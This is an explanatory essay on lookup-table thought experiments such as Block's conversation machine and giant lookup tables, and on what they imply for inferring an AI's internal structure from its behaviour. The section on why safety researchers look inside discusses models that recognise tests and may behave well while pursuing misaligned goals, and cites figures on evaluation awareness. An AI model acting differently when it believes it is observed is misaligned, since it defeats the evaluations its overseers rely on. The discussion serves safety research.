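# Lookup-table thought experiments in AI safety: what they show and why they mislead

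## What a lookup-table agent is and what it is meant to disprove

A lookup table is a stored list that pairs each possible input with an output. A lookup-table agent has a table that lists one action for every sequence of observations it could receive, and it does nothing except retrieve that action. Philosophers and AI researchers imagine such agents to argue that a system could behave intelligently without having beliefs or goals, or doing any planning. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a well-known version, a machine that holds a conversation by retrieval alone. Critics argue that a table of the required size could not exist and so teaches little, or that the thinking took place earlier, when somebody worked out the entries. AI safety researchers took up the example because they need to know, in practice, how much they can infer from a model's behaviour about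 what goes on inside it.

### Tables with a history as the key

A simple lookup table is one that lists the products of all pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 100, which takes 10,000 entries. To multiply 37 by 48, a user finds the entry for that pair and reads 1,776. No multiplication happens during the lookup, and the user need not know what multiplication is. The table has no entry for 101 times 3, though anyone who can multiply could work it out. Russell and Norvig (2010), in the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, mention the huge tables of square roots that engineers and schoolchildren used before the 1970s, which have since been replaced by a five-line program on a calculator.

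An agent needs a richer key. What to do now often depends on what happened earlier, so the table has to match on the history, the whole sequence of observations so far, and not only on the latest one. Russell and Norvig illustrate this with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its sensors register which square it is on and whether there is dirt there, which makes four possible observations. At each step the table-driven program adds the new observation to the end of a stored sequence, looks up that sequence in the table and returns the action it finds. There are 4 possible histories after one observation and 16 after two. If $|P|$ is the number of different observations and $T$ the number that the agent will receive in its lifetime, the table needs

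$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} |P|^t$$

rows.

Russell and Norvig write that specifying an agent's action for every possible history covers "more or less everything there is to say about the agent". They then distinguish the agent function, which is the abstract mapping from histories to actions, from the agent program, which is the concrete mechanism that produces those actions in a physical device. Anyone can, in principle, write down any agent's function as a table by recording what the agent does. A lookup-table agent is the unusual case in which the table is also the mechanism. A *giant lookup table*, or GLUT, is an imagined table large enough to reproduce everything a person or an advanced agent would do over a fixed period.

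### Behaviour and structure

Russell and Norvig apply the word "agent" to anything that perceives and acts, which they admit would include even a pocket calculator. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, reserves it for systems with a particular kind of internal structure. He uses *policy* for anything that turns a history into an action, whether or not it has that structure.

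In Altair's account, a policy behaves like an agent if it steers events away from the course they would otherwise take and towards a particular kind of outcome, and does so across many different situations. A policy of always following the left-hand wall solves every maze without loops, but it is useless outside mazes, so it hardly counts as an agent.

Agent-like structure is a matter of parts. Altair's working hypothesis names three:

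- a world model, which starts out ignorant of which world it is in and updates as observations arrive;
- a planning module, which finds candidate actions and uses the world model to predict their outcomes;
- a representation of values, which settles which predicted outcome is best, and so which action the system takes.

Researchers disagree about how separate these parts have to be. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, wants a search process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan, with almost no other interaction with the rest of the system. Altair's research group Dovetail is more permissive. Its wiki page *Agent* allows the world model to be mixed up with the planning, as long as the system can still be said to have some positive degree of agent structure. A lookup table meets neither standard, because nothing in its rows predicts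 or compares anything.

Programmers know well that two programs can have the same behaviour but different structures. Dovetail's *Behavior versus structure* gives the example of quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list but use quite different steps to produce it.

### A task with fourteen rows

A very small task makes the difference easy to inspect. Observations are 0 or 1, actions are 0 or 1, and the policy has to repeat the first observation at every step. If the first observation is 1, the right action is 1 for ever after, whatever comes in later. Over three steps the complete table looks like this, with the oldest observation written first:

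| Step | Histories with action 0 | Histories with action 1 | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 00, 01 | 10, 11 | 4 |
| 3 | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 8 |

That makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 rows. With two possible observations, a task of $T$ steps requires $2^{T+1} - 2$ rows, so 20 steps require 2,097,150. A program for the same task only has to store the first observation and output it at every step, which takes a couple of instructions however long the task runs.

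Neither the table nor the program is an agent in Altair's sense. The program keeps one bit of memory and does not plan. But the two produce identical outputs over the period the table covers, so an observer who sees only the 0s and 1s cannot tell which one is running.

The example also shows how general the table format is. Each of the 14 rows could hold either action, so there are $2^{14}$ = 16,384 possible tables. Exactly one performs the task on every history, and the others perform it badly or do something else. Any policy for these three steps that does not act at random, however sophisticated its mechanism, takes the same actions as one of these tables.

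### Three claims that the table is aimed at

People use lookup tables against three claims that are easy to run together.

The *sufficiency claim* is that anything that responds intelligently in every situation is intelligent, and anything that steers the world like an agent is an agent. Block attacked a strong form of it, which defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say. A single possible lookup table refutes the claim, provided one agrees that the table is not intelligent. The table doesn't have to be built, because a definition of intelligence must be right about possible objects as well as actual ones. One can still keep the claim by accepting that the table is intelligent.

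The *necessity claim* is that agent-like behaviour requires agent-like structure. On this view, behaviour is evidence of the structure but is distinct from it.

Dovetail's *Agent* gives a decent argument that a policy that reliably improves matters must have some kind of model of its environment. A sequence of actions that improves matters in one environment may make them worse in another, so the policy must be using its observations to determine which environment it is in, and must therefore have a model of it. A lookup table shows that this last step does not follow. The table's actions do depend on its observations, since every history has its own row, and it will act differently in different environments. But it uses the history only to find the right row, and it contains no model for predicting what would follow from an action. Altair grants that a table version could exist for any policy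 that performs well. One possible table is enough to refute the argument's conclusion, which is that the behaviour *requires* a model.

Less complete counterexamples are easier to dismiss. In the discussion below Wentworth's post, one commenter imagines a computer that waits 24 hours and then uses a ready-made exploit to take over machines across the internet. From outside, the computer seems to be steering, though it has no world model or planning routine. Another commenter replies that it steers only until someone patches the flaw. A complete table would not have that weakness during the period it covers, because it would include rows for the histories in which the patch arrives, but it would have to be enormous to hold them all.

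The *probability claim* is that agent-like behaviour makes agent-like structure likely. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* states a modest version, that a system with agent-like behaviour "probably has agent-like structure". Wentworth hopes for a stronger theorem, in which the probability approaches 1 as models grow or as the pressure to perform increases.

A merely possible table leaves this claim standing. Suppose that a training process yields a well-behaved policy with agent-like structure with probability $a$, and a well-behaved policy without it with probability $b$. The chance that a given well-behaved policy has the structure is then

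$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The thought experiment shows that well-behaved policies without the structure are conceivable, but not how large $b$ is. If, for illustration, $a$ were 1 in 100 and $b$ were 1 in 10,000, the answer would be about 99 per cent. Similarly, a carved stamp can make footprints without feet, but its existence gives a hiker no reason to doubt that somebody walked the path ahead.

Evidence against the probability claim would have to be about $b$, how often the processes that produce real AI systems produce something like a table. Wentworth requires even more of a disproof. He argues that a proof may use any mathematical framework that plausibly applies to the real world, while a disproof has to rule out all such frameworks and hold even for environments with the regularities of actual physics. This rule favors those who hope the claim is true, but it is probably fair while the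 terms remain this loose, because by Altair's account the claim has not yet been stated precisely enough to be true or false.

### Why safety researchers ask what is inside

Developers mostly see a model's behaviour, and only a sample of it. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can put a model in every possible environment. The company relies on tests in narrower settings, and it treats how well the results carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central research problem.

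The toy task shows how a sample can mislead. Suppose a tester tries only the constant streams, 000 and 111, which cover 6 of the 14 rows. A policy that repeats the *first* observation and a policy that repeats the *latest* one agree on all six of those rows, but they disagree on six of the eight untested rows.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) raised the same worry about systems that pursue goals in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for the red objects instead of a door. This would be worse than an ordinary malfunction because the agent would pursue the wrong goal competently. Hubinger and colleagues hold that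 whether a system is searching for ways to achieve an objective depends on the algorithm it runs, and that its outputs are not enough to establish this.

A mild version of the effect appears in a real language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way through small grids. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time, so those runs could not show whether it would also go for a key it didn't need. The researchers then removed the door, making the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. It reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, so the key was more a distraction than a rival goal. Arghal and colleagues add the more serious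 possibility that a system with misaligned goals could behave well because doing so is useful to it, and they argue for examining internal representations alongside behaviour.

That possibility is more worrying if models can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find than it expects. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) cites a figure Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internals linked a concrete choice it made to its treatment of the situation as a test. The figures for three other recent Anthropic models ranged from 32 to 36 per cent. cheema complains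 that Anthropic gives little idea of which way this pushes behaviour. The direction is not obvious, because OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming" respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

Knowing an AI's internal structure would help with the cases that tests miss. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, imagines two AIs that score equally well in training, one of which has learned to compute the best strategy and the other to look it up. No finite set of inputs and outputs can rule out the table by itself. The two may still act differently on inputs outside the training environment, and someone who knew which AI was which could partly predict how. Dovetail's researchers conclude from this that agent-like structure is the dangerous property, because an AI that has it will also behave like an agent in situations nobody tested.

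On that view, either answer to the probability claim would be useful. Dovetail reasons that if the claim is true, behaviour alone puts a bound on how agentic a system is. If it is false, there could be systems that perform well across a wide range of environments without being agents, and these would be less dangerous. But a table whose rows contain harmful actions does the same harm as an agent that would choose them, as long as it only meets situations its rows cover, though it has no means of pursuing the harm beyond those situations.

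Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a measurement of it only indicates how well some formal model fits the system. They find technical and conceptual problems both in inferring goals from behaviour and in probing for them in a model's internal states. If they are right, there may be no single answer to whether the probability claim holds for a neural network, because researchers can reasonably disagree about what counts as a world model or a goal. The objection is much weaker for the lookup table, whose contents are fully specified and undisputed.

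## Block's machine and the case against judging by behaviour

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer in other rooms and tries to work out which is which. The person tries to help the interrogator, while the computer may do anything it can to mislead, such as pausing for a long time over a multiplication and then giving a slightly wrong answer.

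In 1956 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the computer scientist John McCarthy described a problem with Turing's definition of thinking in the opening pages of *Automata Studies*, a volume they edited. They wrote that somebody could, in principle, design a machine with an arbitrarily chosen response to every possible input, where the input includes everything that has happened in the exchange so far. The machine would only look up each reply in a "dictionary". With a suitable dictionary, it would satisfy Turing's definition but not fit the usual idea of thinking. Shannon and McCarthy concluded that a definition of thinking has to include something about how a machine arrives at its responses, as McDermott (2013) notes in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*.

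Philosophers have rediscovered the objection several times. Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, notes that most people now credit it to Block, who sketched the machine in 1978 and discussed it fully in 1981. In a later textbook chapter, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block reports that Stephen White came up with it independently in 1982 and that the nickname "Blockhead" came from Frank Jackson. Block went beyond Shannon and McCarthy by arguing against a much stronger version of the behavioural view and by replying to a long list of objections.

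### The view under attack

Behaviourism here means the attempt to define mental terms by behaviour. A crude behaviourist definition based on Turing's test equates being intelligent with passing the test. Under that definition, it makes no sense to ask whether a system that failed was intelligent but unlucky. Block therefore repairs the definition before attacking it, by replacing passing the test with being disposed to pass it.

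A bigger problem is that human judges are unreliable. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitates a psychiatrist by scanning for key words, so a sentence about someone's father gets a stock reply about fathers. One version has 200 lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. At a public contest in Boston in 1991, where Block was a referee, five of the ten judges took a variant of ELIZA for a human. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and mark down an intelligent machine for its machine-like style. Block therefore drops the judge. For the sake of argument, he grants the behaviourist a definition of a "sensible" reply that doesn't mention minds, though he doubts anyone could produce one.

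The last repair deals with people who have the capacity to respond sensibly but no disposition to do so, such as someone who is paralysed or has decided to play dumb. Block calls the resulting view the neo-Turing Test conception. It defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". The system must be able to cope with every remark that anyone *might* have made, so it can't pass just because the questions happened to be easy. By "intelligence" Block means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

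At first, this definition seems to exclude anything unintelligent. A good actor can pretend to be in pain without being in pain, but pretending perfectly to be intelligent, in any conversation, seems to require intelligence.

### How the machine works

Suppose the test lasts an hour. A person can type only so much in an hour, and a keyboard has a limited number of keys, so the number of possible typed conversations is finite. In principle, a very large and clever team could go through them all and keep only those in which the second party's contributions make sense in context. A nonsensical reply would count if the first party had asked for nonsense. Block calls these conversations sensible strings. He suggests that the programmers will be more convincing if they imitate a specific person, such as his Aunt Bertha.

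The string-searching version of the machine then works as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.

The machine continues in this way until the hour is up. In an example from McDermott, the judge opens by remarking on the sunshine, and the machine replies that the forecast was for rain. The judge then admits lying. Only strings that contain all three sentences still match the conversation, and in one of them the next sentence is a joke about having passed the first part of the test. The joke depends on what came before, but the machine only has to match the whole history to produce it.

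In the tree-searching version, the programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark. Below each reply they list every remark the judge could make next, write one reply to each, and so on. A conversation is a path down the tree. In the later chapter, Block renames his aunt Bubbles and gives a sample conversation. Asked to explain general relativity, she tells the judge to ask her nephew, the professor. If the judge then types a string of x's and y's, she replies that her nephew warned her about weird messages.

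The tree avoids much of the string list's repetition. Suppose a toy conversation has three exchanges, and the judge always has two possible remarks, each with two sensible replies. The string list contains $2^6 = 64$ conversations of six sentences each, or 384 sentences. The tree needs only one reply to each history, so it holds 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 remarks and 14 replies. McDermott points out that the machine's own sentences can be left out of the key, because the judge's remarks already determine them. The result is a lookup table of the kind described earlier, with the history of the judge's remarks as the key and a reply as the entry.

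Some practical details could still give the machine away. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so McDermott stores each reply with a list of times at which to print its characters. Judges also must not compare notes before they decide, because two judges who typed the same remarks would get the same replies.

Block extends the example from typed conversation to a robot that acts in every situation as intelligently as a person. This requires the number of possible sensory inputs in a given time to be finite too. He thinks physiology supports this, because rounding every stimulus off to a fine enough grain, as a digital converter does, would make no difference to the brain or to behaviour. But he prefers to rely on a conceptual point. He imagines Martians very much like us, except that their eyes work like film cameras and pass on pictures made of black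 and white dots. That would be no reason to call them unintelligent. If each picture has $n$ dots and a Martian receives $k$ pictures in its lifetime, there are $2^{nk}$ possible sequences of pictures, a finite number. Programmers could in principle list them all and store a suitable movement for each.

### The argument and its weakest premise

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, then nothing could have that capacity and lack intelligence.
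2. The machine is possible, at least in the sense that its description contains no contradiction.
3. The machine has that capacity, for any test of the length its programmers prepared for.
4. The machine is not intelligent.
5. So intelligence is not the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

Block also concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. This conclusion needs slightly more than the five steps, because it requires two systems that behave identically when only one is intelligent. Block admits he hasn't quite shown that the machine could duplicate a real person's responses. He thinks what he has shown is close enough, and adds that the programmers could use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say.

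According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, someone who wants to keep the behaviourist definition has perhaps only two options. The first is to deny that the machine is even logically possible, which means denying that whatever people can coherently conceive is possible. Philosophers dispute that principle, but rejecting it is a large concession to make to save a definition of intelligence. The second option is to say that the machine is intelligent.

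The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4. Block supports it mainly by description, saying that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence on display belongs to its programmers. McDermott reports that almost everyone who hears the argument agrees, but he argues that such a table might share the intelligence of a program it was derived from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions the premise, on the grounds that the machine does process information, even if inefficiently, and that this together with its behaviour might be enough for some level of intelligence.

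Block gives two reasons for premise 4 in his paper: the machine's replies echo other people's intelligence, and its processing is too elementary. In a note he settles on the second. He holds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to echo.

Block's opponent denies that internal processing is relevant to intelligence, so citing it in support of premise 4 assumes what is in dispute. Block's best answer is that a counterexample doesn't need a theory behind it. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, pointing this out would refute the definition, even if the critic couldn't say what life is. This seems right, but it will only persuade people who already find it absurd to call the machine intelligent.

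### The radio and the grandmasters

Block supports his verdict that the machine lacks intelligence by comparing it to a two-way radio. A radio with an intelligent person at the other end also gives sensible replies to whatever one says to it, but nobody credits the radio with intelligence. Like the machine, it conveys somebody else's intelligence. However, the person at the other end of the radio has to hear the question, whereas the machine's programmers never see what the judge types, and their influence ended when they finished the tape. Block therefore says that the machine itself, unlike the radio, has the capacity to respond sensibly.

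The other comparison is a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, taking Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's moves in his game against the second, and the second's replies in his game against the first. Jones looks like a genius until one learns his method, which he found in a comic book. The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that the story is true. Block takes it to show that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for performance to mislead when it merely echoes another system's intelligence.

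Jones is a less helpful parallel than he seems. If one grandmaster were removed, Jones would no longer play good chess, so another test of his *behaviour* would expose him, whereas no behavioural test would expose the machine within its hour. Another of Block's examples is closer to the machine. In it, a person who understands only English has memorised responses in Chinese. As with the machine, somebody else prepared everything in advance, and with enough memorised strings, no remark would catch the person out. But this example is so close to the machine that anyone who doubts premise 4 will probably have the same doubt about the person's replies.

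### Objections and replies

Block considers the objection that his argument proves too much, because programmers write every program and so any intelligent machine might display only its programmers' intelligence (Objection 1). He replies that he relies on no such principle. If people ever build an intelligent machine, they will presumably give it general mechanisms for learning and solving problems. What it does with them will be its own achievement, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own however much the parents did to produce it. The string-searching machine is different because somebody thought of each reply. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer can say that Jones came up with it. This is a good reply to the objection, but it depends on the machine's replies echoing its programmers' intelligence, which Block elsewhere treats as inessential. For the accidental tape, he would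 have to appeal to the simplicity of the processing instead.

Another objection is that Block may just be redefining "intelligence", since people normally judge it by what goes in and what comes out, and he adds a condition about what happens inside (Objection 3). He answers partly with the story of Jones and partly with an idea from the philosopher Hilary Putnam about words for natural kinds. Something can pass all the usual tests for belonging to a kind and still not belong, because its underlying nature is different. A scientist who discovers this has not changed the meaning of the word.

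That reply is open to a charge of chauvinism (Objection 3a). The objection is that a system shouldn't have to be scientifically like a human being to count as intelligent, and that if it has "shmintelligence" instead, we have no grounds for saying that intelligence is better. Block replies that he does not require similarity to humans. He describes Martians whose psychological mechanisms differ from ours as much as one engineer's design differs from another's, and says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that at least one kind of processing, the kind in his machine, *cannot* produce intelligent behaviour. He says it lacks a "richness" that may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving, though he wishes he could say more about what this richness is. The vagueness does little damage to the counterexample, since searching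 a list for a match is about as far from rich as processing gets. But it makes the argument of very little use for judging a system whose insides are more complicated than a list.

Block is not very sure what he would say if human beings turned out to process information in just this way (Objection 4). On one theory of reference, the word "intelligence" applies to whatever humans do in their heads, so he would have to admit that the machine is intelligent. He compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can grant that God would exist in that case and remain an atheist. In a note, though, Block indicates that he would resist even the conditional admission, because he thinks a string-searcher fails a minimal requirement for intelligence, much as no brick could turn out to have been Moses. He doesn't take seriously the possibility that humans are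 such machines. Somebody long ago would have to have recorded each remark a person would hear, along with a response, and put both into the person's brain. He also regards the evidence from cognitive psychology as overwhelmingly against the possibility.

The most interesting objections concern the length of the test. Objection 7 is that the programmers have to know how long the test will be, so a fairer test would end at a random time. Block answers that people have limits too. Few humans could pass a test lasting ninety years, and none could pass one lasting five hundred. Even if medicine ended ageing, accidents would still kill people eventually, and the programmers could prepare a tape as long as the median lifespan.

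The critic can then say that people stop only because something interferes, such as boredom, forgetting or death (Objection 7a). Without these, a person could continue a conversation for ever, while the machine would still reach the end of its tape. Block concedes this, but replies that describing what to leave out requires distinguishing a person's language mechanisms from their memory and motivation, and a behaviourist isn't entitled to talk about such components. This reply works against behaviourists. For anyone else, Block has conceded a real difference between the machine and a person, similar to the difference between a times table that stops at 100 and someone who can multiply.

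A more careful critic sets aside only death from natural causes, which can be done without mentioning mental mechanisms (Objection 7b). Block replies that people might still become unable to continue, because nobody knows whether they can erase long-term memories to make room for new ones. If they can't, a definition that requires endless conversation would exclude humans. And if human memory held at most two hundred years of conversation, a machine whose strings looped back to the beginning after a thousand years might go on indefinitely without any human noticing the repetition. He also imagines programmers who keep adding tape ahead of the conversation without seeing what the judge types. These cases get increasingly strange, but they are enough if the argument needs only logical possibility.

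### Ben-Yami's reply

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but denies that its internal processing is the reason. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *Turing Tests, Chinese Rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian Vagueness and Descartes*, he said we know the machine is unintelligent because it can only reproduce answers that somebody gave it in advance. If the programmers had given it stupid answers, it would have answered stupidly. In his view, this is a fact about the machine's linguistic behaviour, and the judge is fooled only because they don't know it. Block's example would then support a form of behaviourism. Ben-Yami follows Wittgenstein in concluding that, as far as psychology is concerned, the processes inside may be chaotic.

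Ben-Yami is right that people seem to judge the machine by thinking about where its answers came from. But he relies on what the machine would have said with a different tape, which is an odd fact to call behavioural. For the length of the test, no possible sequence of remarks would draw a foolish reply from the machine, so nothing in its actual or potential responses counts against it. A judge couldn't discover what it would have said with a different tape by talking to it; someone would have to open the machine or ask the programmers.

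The accidental tape is also a problem for Ben-Yami. Nobody gave that machine its answers, so if he still calls it unintelligent, he presumably has to say that its answers were *stored* in advance, which sounds like a description of its mechanism.

He has some room to respond because he does not hold the view that Block attacked. In the interview with Marshall, he rejects the way Gilbert Ryle and other philosophers tried to identify psychological facts with facts about behaviour and dispositions. He proposes instead that questions about someone's mind must be settled by things that are public or can be made public, including but not limited to behaviour. A programmer's work on a tape could count as public in this sense.

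Block and Ben-Yami therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. On both accounts, a system could hold a flawless conversation for an hour and have no intelligence, so the sufficiency claim fails on both. They disagree about what kind of further fact would settle whether the system is intelligent. Block's answer covers the accidental tape, and Ben-Yami's doesn't obviously do so. This is a reason to prefer Block's answer, at least for readers who share his verdict on that case.

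### A conclusion about concepts

Block is attacking a definition, so it doesn't matter to his argument that the machine would be far too large to build. The behaviourist also can't answer him by requiring the processing to be efficient, because that is already a condition on what happens inside the machine.

This argument may not apply to Turing. Copeland finds no textual evidence that Turing meant to define thinking. Turing called success in the game a criterion, and later said that he was not trying to give a definition. A test, unlike a definition, only has to work in the actual world. On Copeland's reading, the lookup table shows that in some very different world, where computers can store and quickly search a table of astronomical size, something could play the game well without thinking. McDermott agrees that Turing was not offering a definition but says he can't see what difference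 the possible worlds make.

Probabilities matter when the question is how much a good performance should raise someone's confidence that a machine is intelligent. Turing put his own forecast as a probability. He expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that success in many long games against skilled interrogators would be much stronger evidence of intelligence than one short success, though later evidence could still overturn it. Block's machine doesn't show how often unintelligent systems succeed, so it doesn't weaken such evidence, and Block doesn't claim that it does. In the later chapter he accepts that performance is evidence of mental competence and objects only to treating it as the subject matter of psychology. He borrows a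 comparison from the linguist Noam Chomsky, that this is like calling physics the science of meter readings.

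## How large the table would be, and whether that matters

A lookup table that could carry on an hour's conversation would not fit in the observable universe. Most people who argue about lookup tables accept this, and Block raises it as Objection 6 to his own argument. They disagree about whether a table that can't exist is evidence of anything.

### Counting the entries

The table needs an entry for every history, so its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky limits the conversation to twenty remarks of ten words each. All the words come from Basic English, a simplified form of the language with a vocabulary of 850. That leaves 200 places to fill with 850 options for each, so the table has

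$$850^{200} \approx 7.65 \times 10^{585}$$

entries.

Block counts sentences instead of words. He uses the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that $10^{15}$ of them also make sense. An hour's test might need 100 sentences, which gives $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ strings for the string-searching machine. The tree-searching machine stores only one reply to each history, so if the judge types half of the sentences, it needs only about $10^{750}$ branches.

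McDermott counts everything a judge could type, including nonsense, since a judge could use nonsense to expose a machine that had no reply to it. A single remark of 500 characters can take about $7.3 \times 10^{988}$ forms. He reduces this to $3.3 \times 10^{367}$ by restricting the judge to the 10,000 most common words, a few invented words and a little punctuation. Even then, one remark has more possible forms than the observable universe has Planck volumes (cubes about $1.6 \times 10^{-35}$ metres across), of which he counts about $2 \times 10^{185}$. McDermott says a tree covering fifty exchanges would have $10^{17,500}$ nodes, though his figures give about $10^{18,400}$ when multiplied.

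The same arithmetic applies to language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $(10^5)^{100} = 10^{500}$ possible inputs of 100 tokens, the length of a short English paragraph. Current models accept inputs thousands of times longer.

These estimates differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, so none of the figures is very reliable. But even the smallest table would be more than $10^{300}$ times too big to fit in the universe, even if every Planck volume stored one entry.

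### A book for adding numbers

Conversation is a messy example because nobody can say exactly which replies are sensible. *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009) uses arithmetic instead. The paper responds to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself in a room, answering messages in Chinese by following the instructions in a book. His replies pass for a native speaker's although he understands no Chinese, and Searle holds that he still wouldn't understand it if he memorised the book. Levesque objects that this depends on what is in the book.

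He imagines a person who can't add, sitting in a room. Messages arrive with twenty ten-digit numbers, which fit on one side of a sheet of paper, and the person has to send back the sum. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on, then copies out the answer at the end. The person is plainly not adding. But Book A has $(10^{10})^{20} = 10^{200}$ entries, so even if the universe had $10^{100}$ atoms, each atom would have to store $10^{100}$ numbers.

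A partial copy would be useless. If the book held $10^{20}$ of the answers, which Levesque puts at the limit of what anyone could build, the chance that it contained the answer for a randomly chosen list would be 1 in $10^{180}$.

Book B does the job in a few pages. It contains a ten-by-ten table with the sums of single digits, and instructions for working along the columns from right to left, carrying as needed. Levesque claims that anyone who follows it is really adding, whether or not they have heard of addition. He also describes two books in between, which use the same column method with bigger stored tables:

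| Book | Stored sums | Lookups for one list |
|---|---|---|
| A: the whole answer | $10^{200}$ | 1 |
| C: pairs of ten-digit numbers | $10^{20}$ | 20, plus the carrying |
| D: pairs of two-digit numbers | 10,000 | about 300 |
| B: pairs of single digits | 100 | 600 |

Levesque counts Books B, C and D as addition, even though Book C works in base $10^{10}$ with a very large memorised table. So using a stored table doesn't disqualify a method. He cares whether the method takes the numbers apart and combines partial results, because such a method extends easily to longer lists, while Book A can't handle a twenty-first number. "Size matters," he writes, and he accepts that if the task were to add only *two* ten-digit numbers, someone could do it by pure lookup without knowing how to add.

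Levesque therefore calls it vacuous to say that Book A is possible in principle. He reaches his positive conclusion, that every physically possible way of producing the sums is addition, a little too easily. He defines addition broadly enough to include almost any method that breaks the problem into pieces, so little besides the complete table falls outside the definition. Conversation has no such agreed definition. He argues that unrestricted Chinese must be harder to fake than twenty-number sums, and he is clearly right if the fake is a complete table. It is less clear that he has ruled out every other kind of fake, and he admits that at present people can only speculate vaguely about what Searle's book would contain.

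### How long a table could keep talking

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber asked how long a conversation the biggest possible table could handle. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) gives the detailed calculation.

Suppose the table occupies a sphere of radius $r$, with $\alpha$ standing for how densely it stores information. (Shieber includes the factor $4\pi/3$ for the volume of a sphere in $\alpha$, so the sphere holds $\alpha r^3$ bits.) Let $\beta$ be the rate at which speech carries information, in bits per second. After $t$ seconds of speech there are about $2^{\beta t}$ different things that someone could have said. The table needs at least one bit for each, so $2^{\beta t}$ can't exceed $\alpha r^3$. Taking logarithms gives the limit on $t$. Shieber's formula has one more term:

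$$t = \frac{\log_2(\alpha r^3)}{k\beta}$$

Here $k$ is the number of one-way signal trips across the radius that must fit into the test. The formula gives the length of the whole test when $k = 1$, and the time available for each trip when $k$ is larger. The time per trip limits how far away the entries can be.

Shieber chooses generous values, which lengthen the conversation the table could cover. For $\alpha$ he allows one bit per Planck volume. For $\beta$ he assumes one bit per character, five characters per word and 200 words per minute, or about 16.7 bits per second. He sets $r$ at half the age of the universe in light years, roughly 6.9 billion. A sphere of that radius holds about $4.9 \times 10^{183}$ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 610, and dividing by 16.7 gives 36.6 seconds of conversation.

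Most of the store would be useless, however, since an entry billions of light years away can't reach the judge in half a minute. If Shieber keeps only the part within about 36.5 light-seconds, the limit falls to 27.2 seconds. That makes some of the remaining store too distant, so he cuts it again, and the answer soon settles at 27.1. He also tried other assumptions:

| Store | Longest test |
|---|---|
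| Observable universe, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| The same, if the universe were ten times older | 37.2 seconds |
| Largest store that a signal can cross once in time | 27.1 seconds |
| Largest store that allows a hundred round trips | 25.7 seconds |
| Sphere the size of the Earth, one bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
| Sphere one mile in radius, one bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
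| Largest store that allows one round trip, with capacity set by surface area | 18.0 seconds |
| Sphere one mile in radius, one terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

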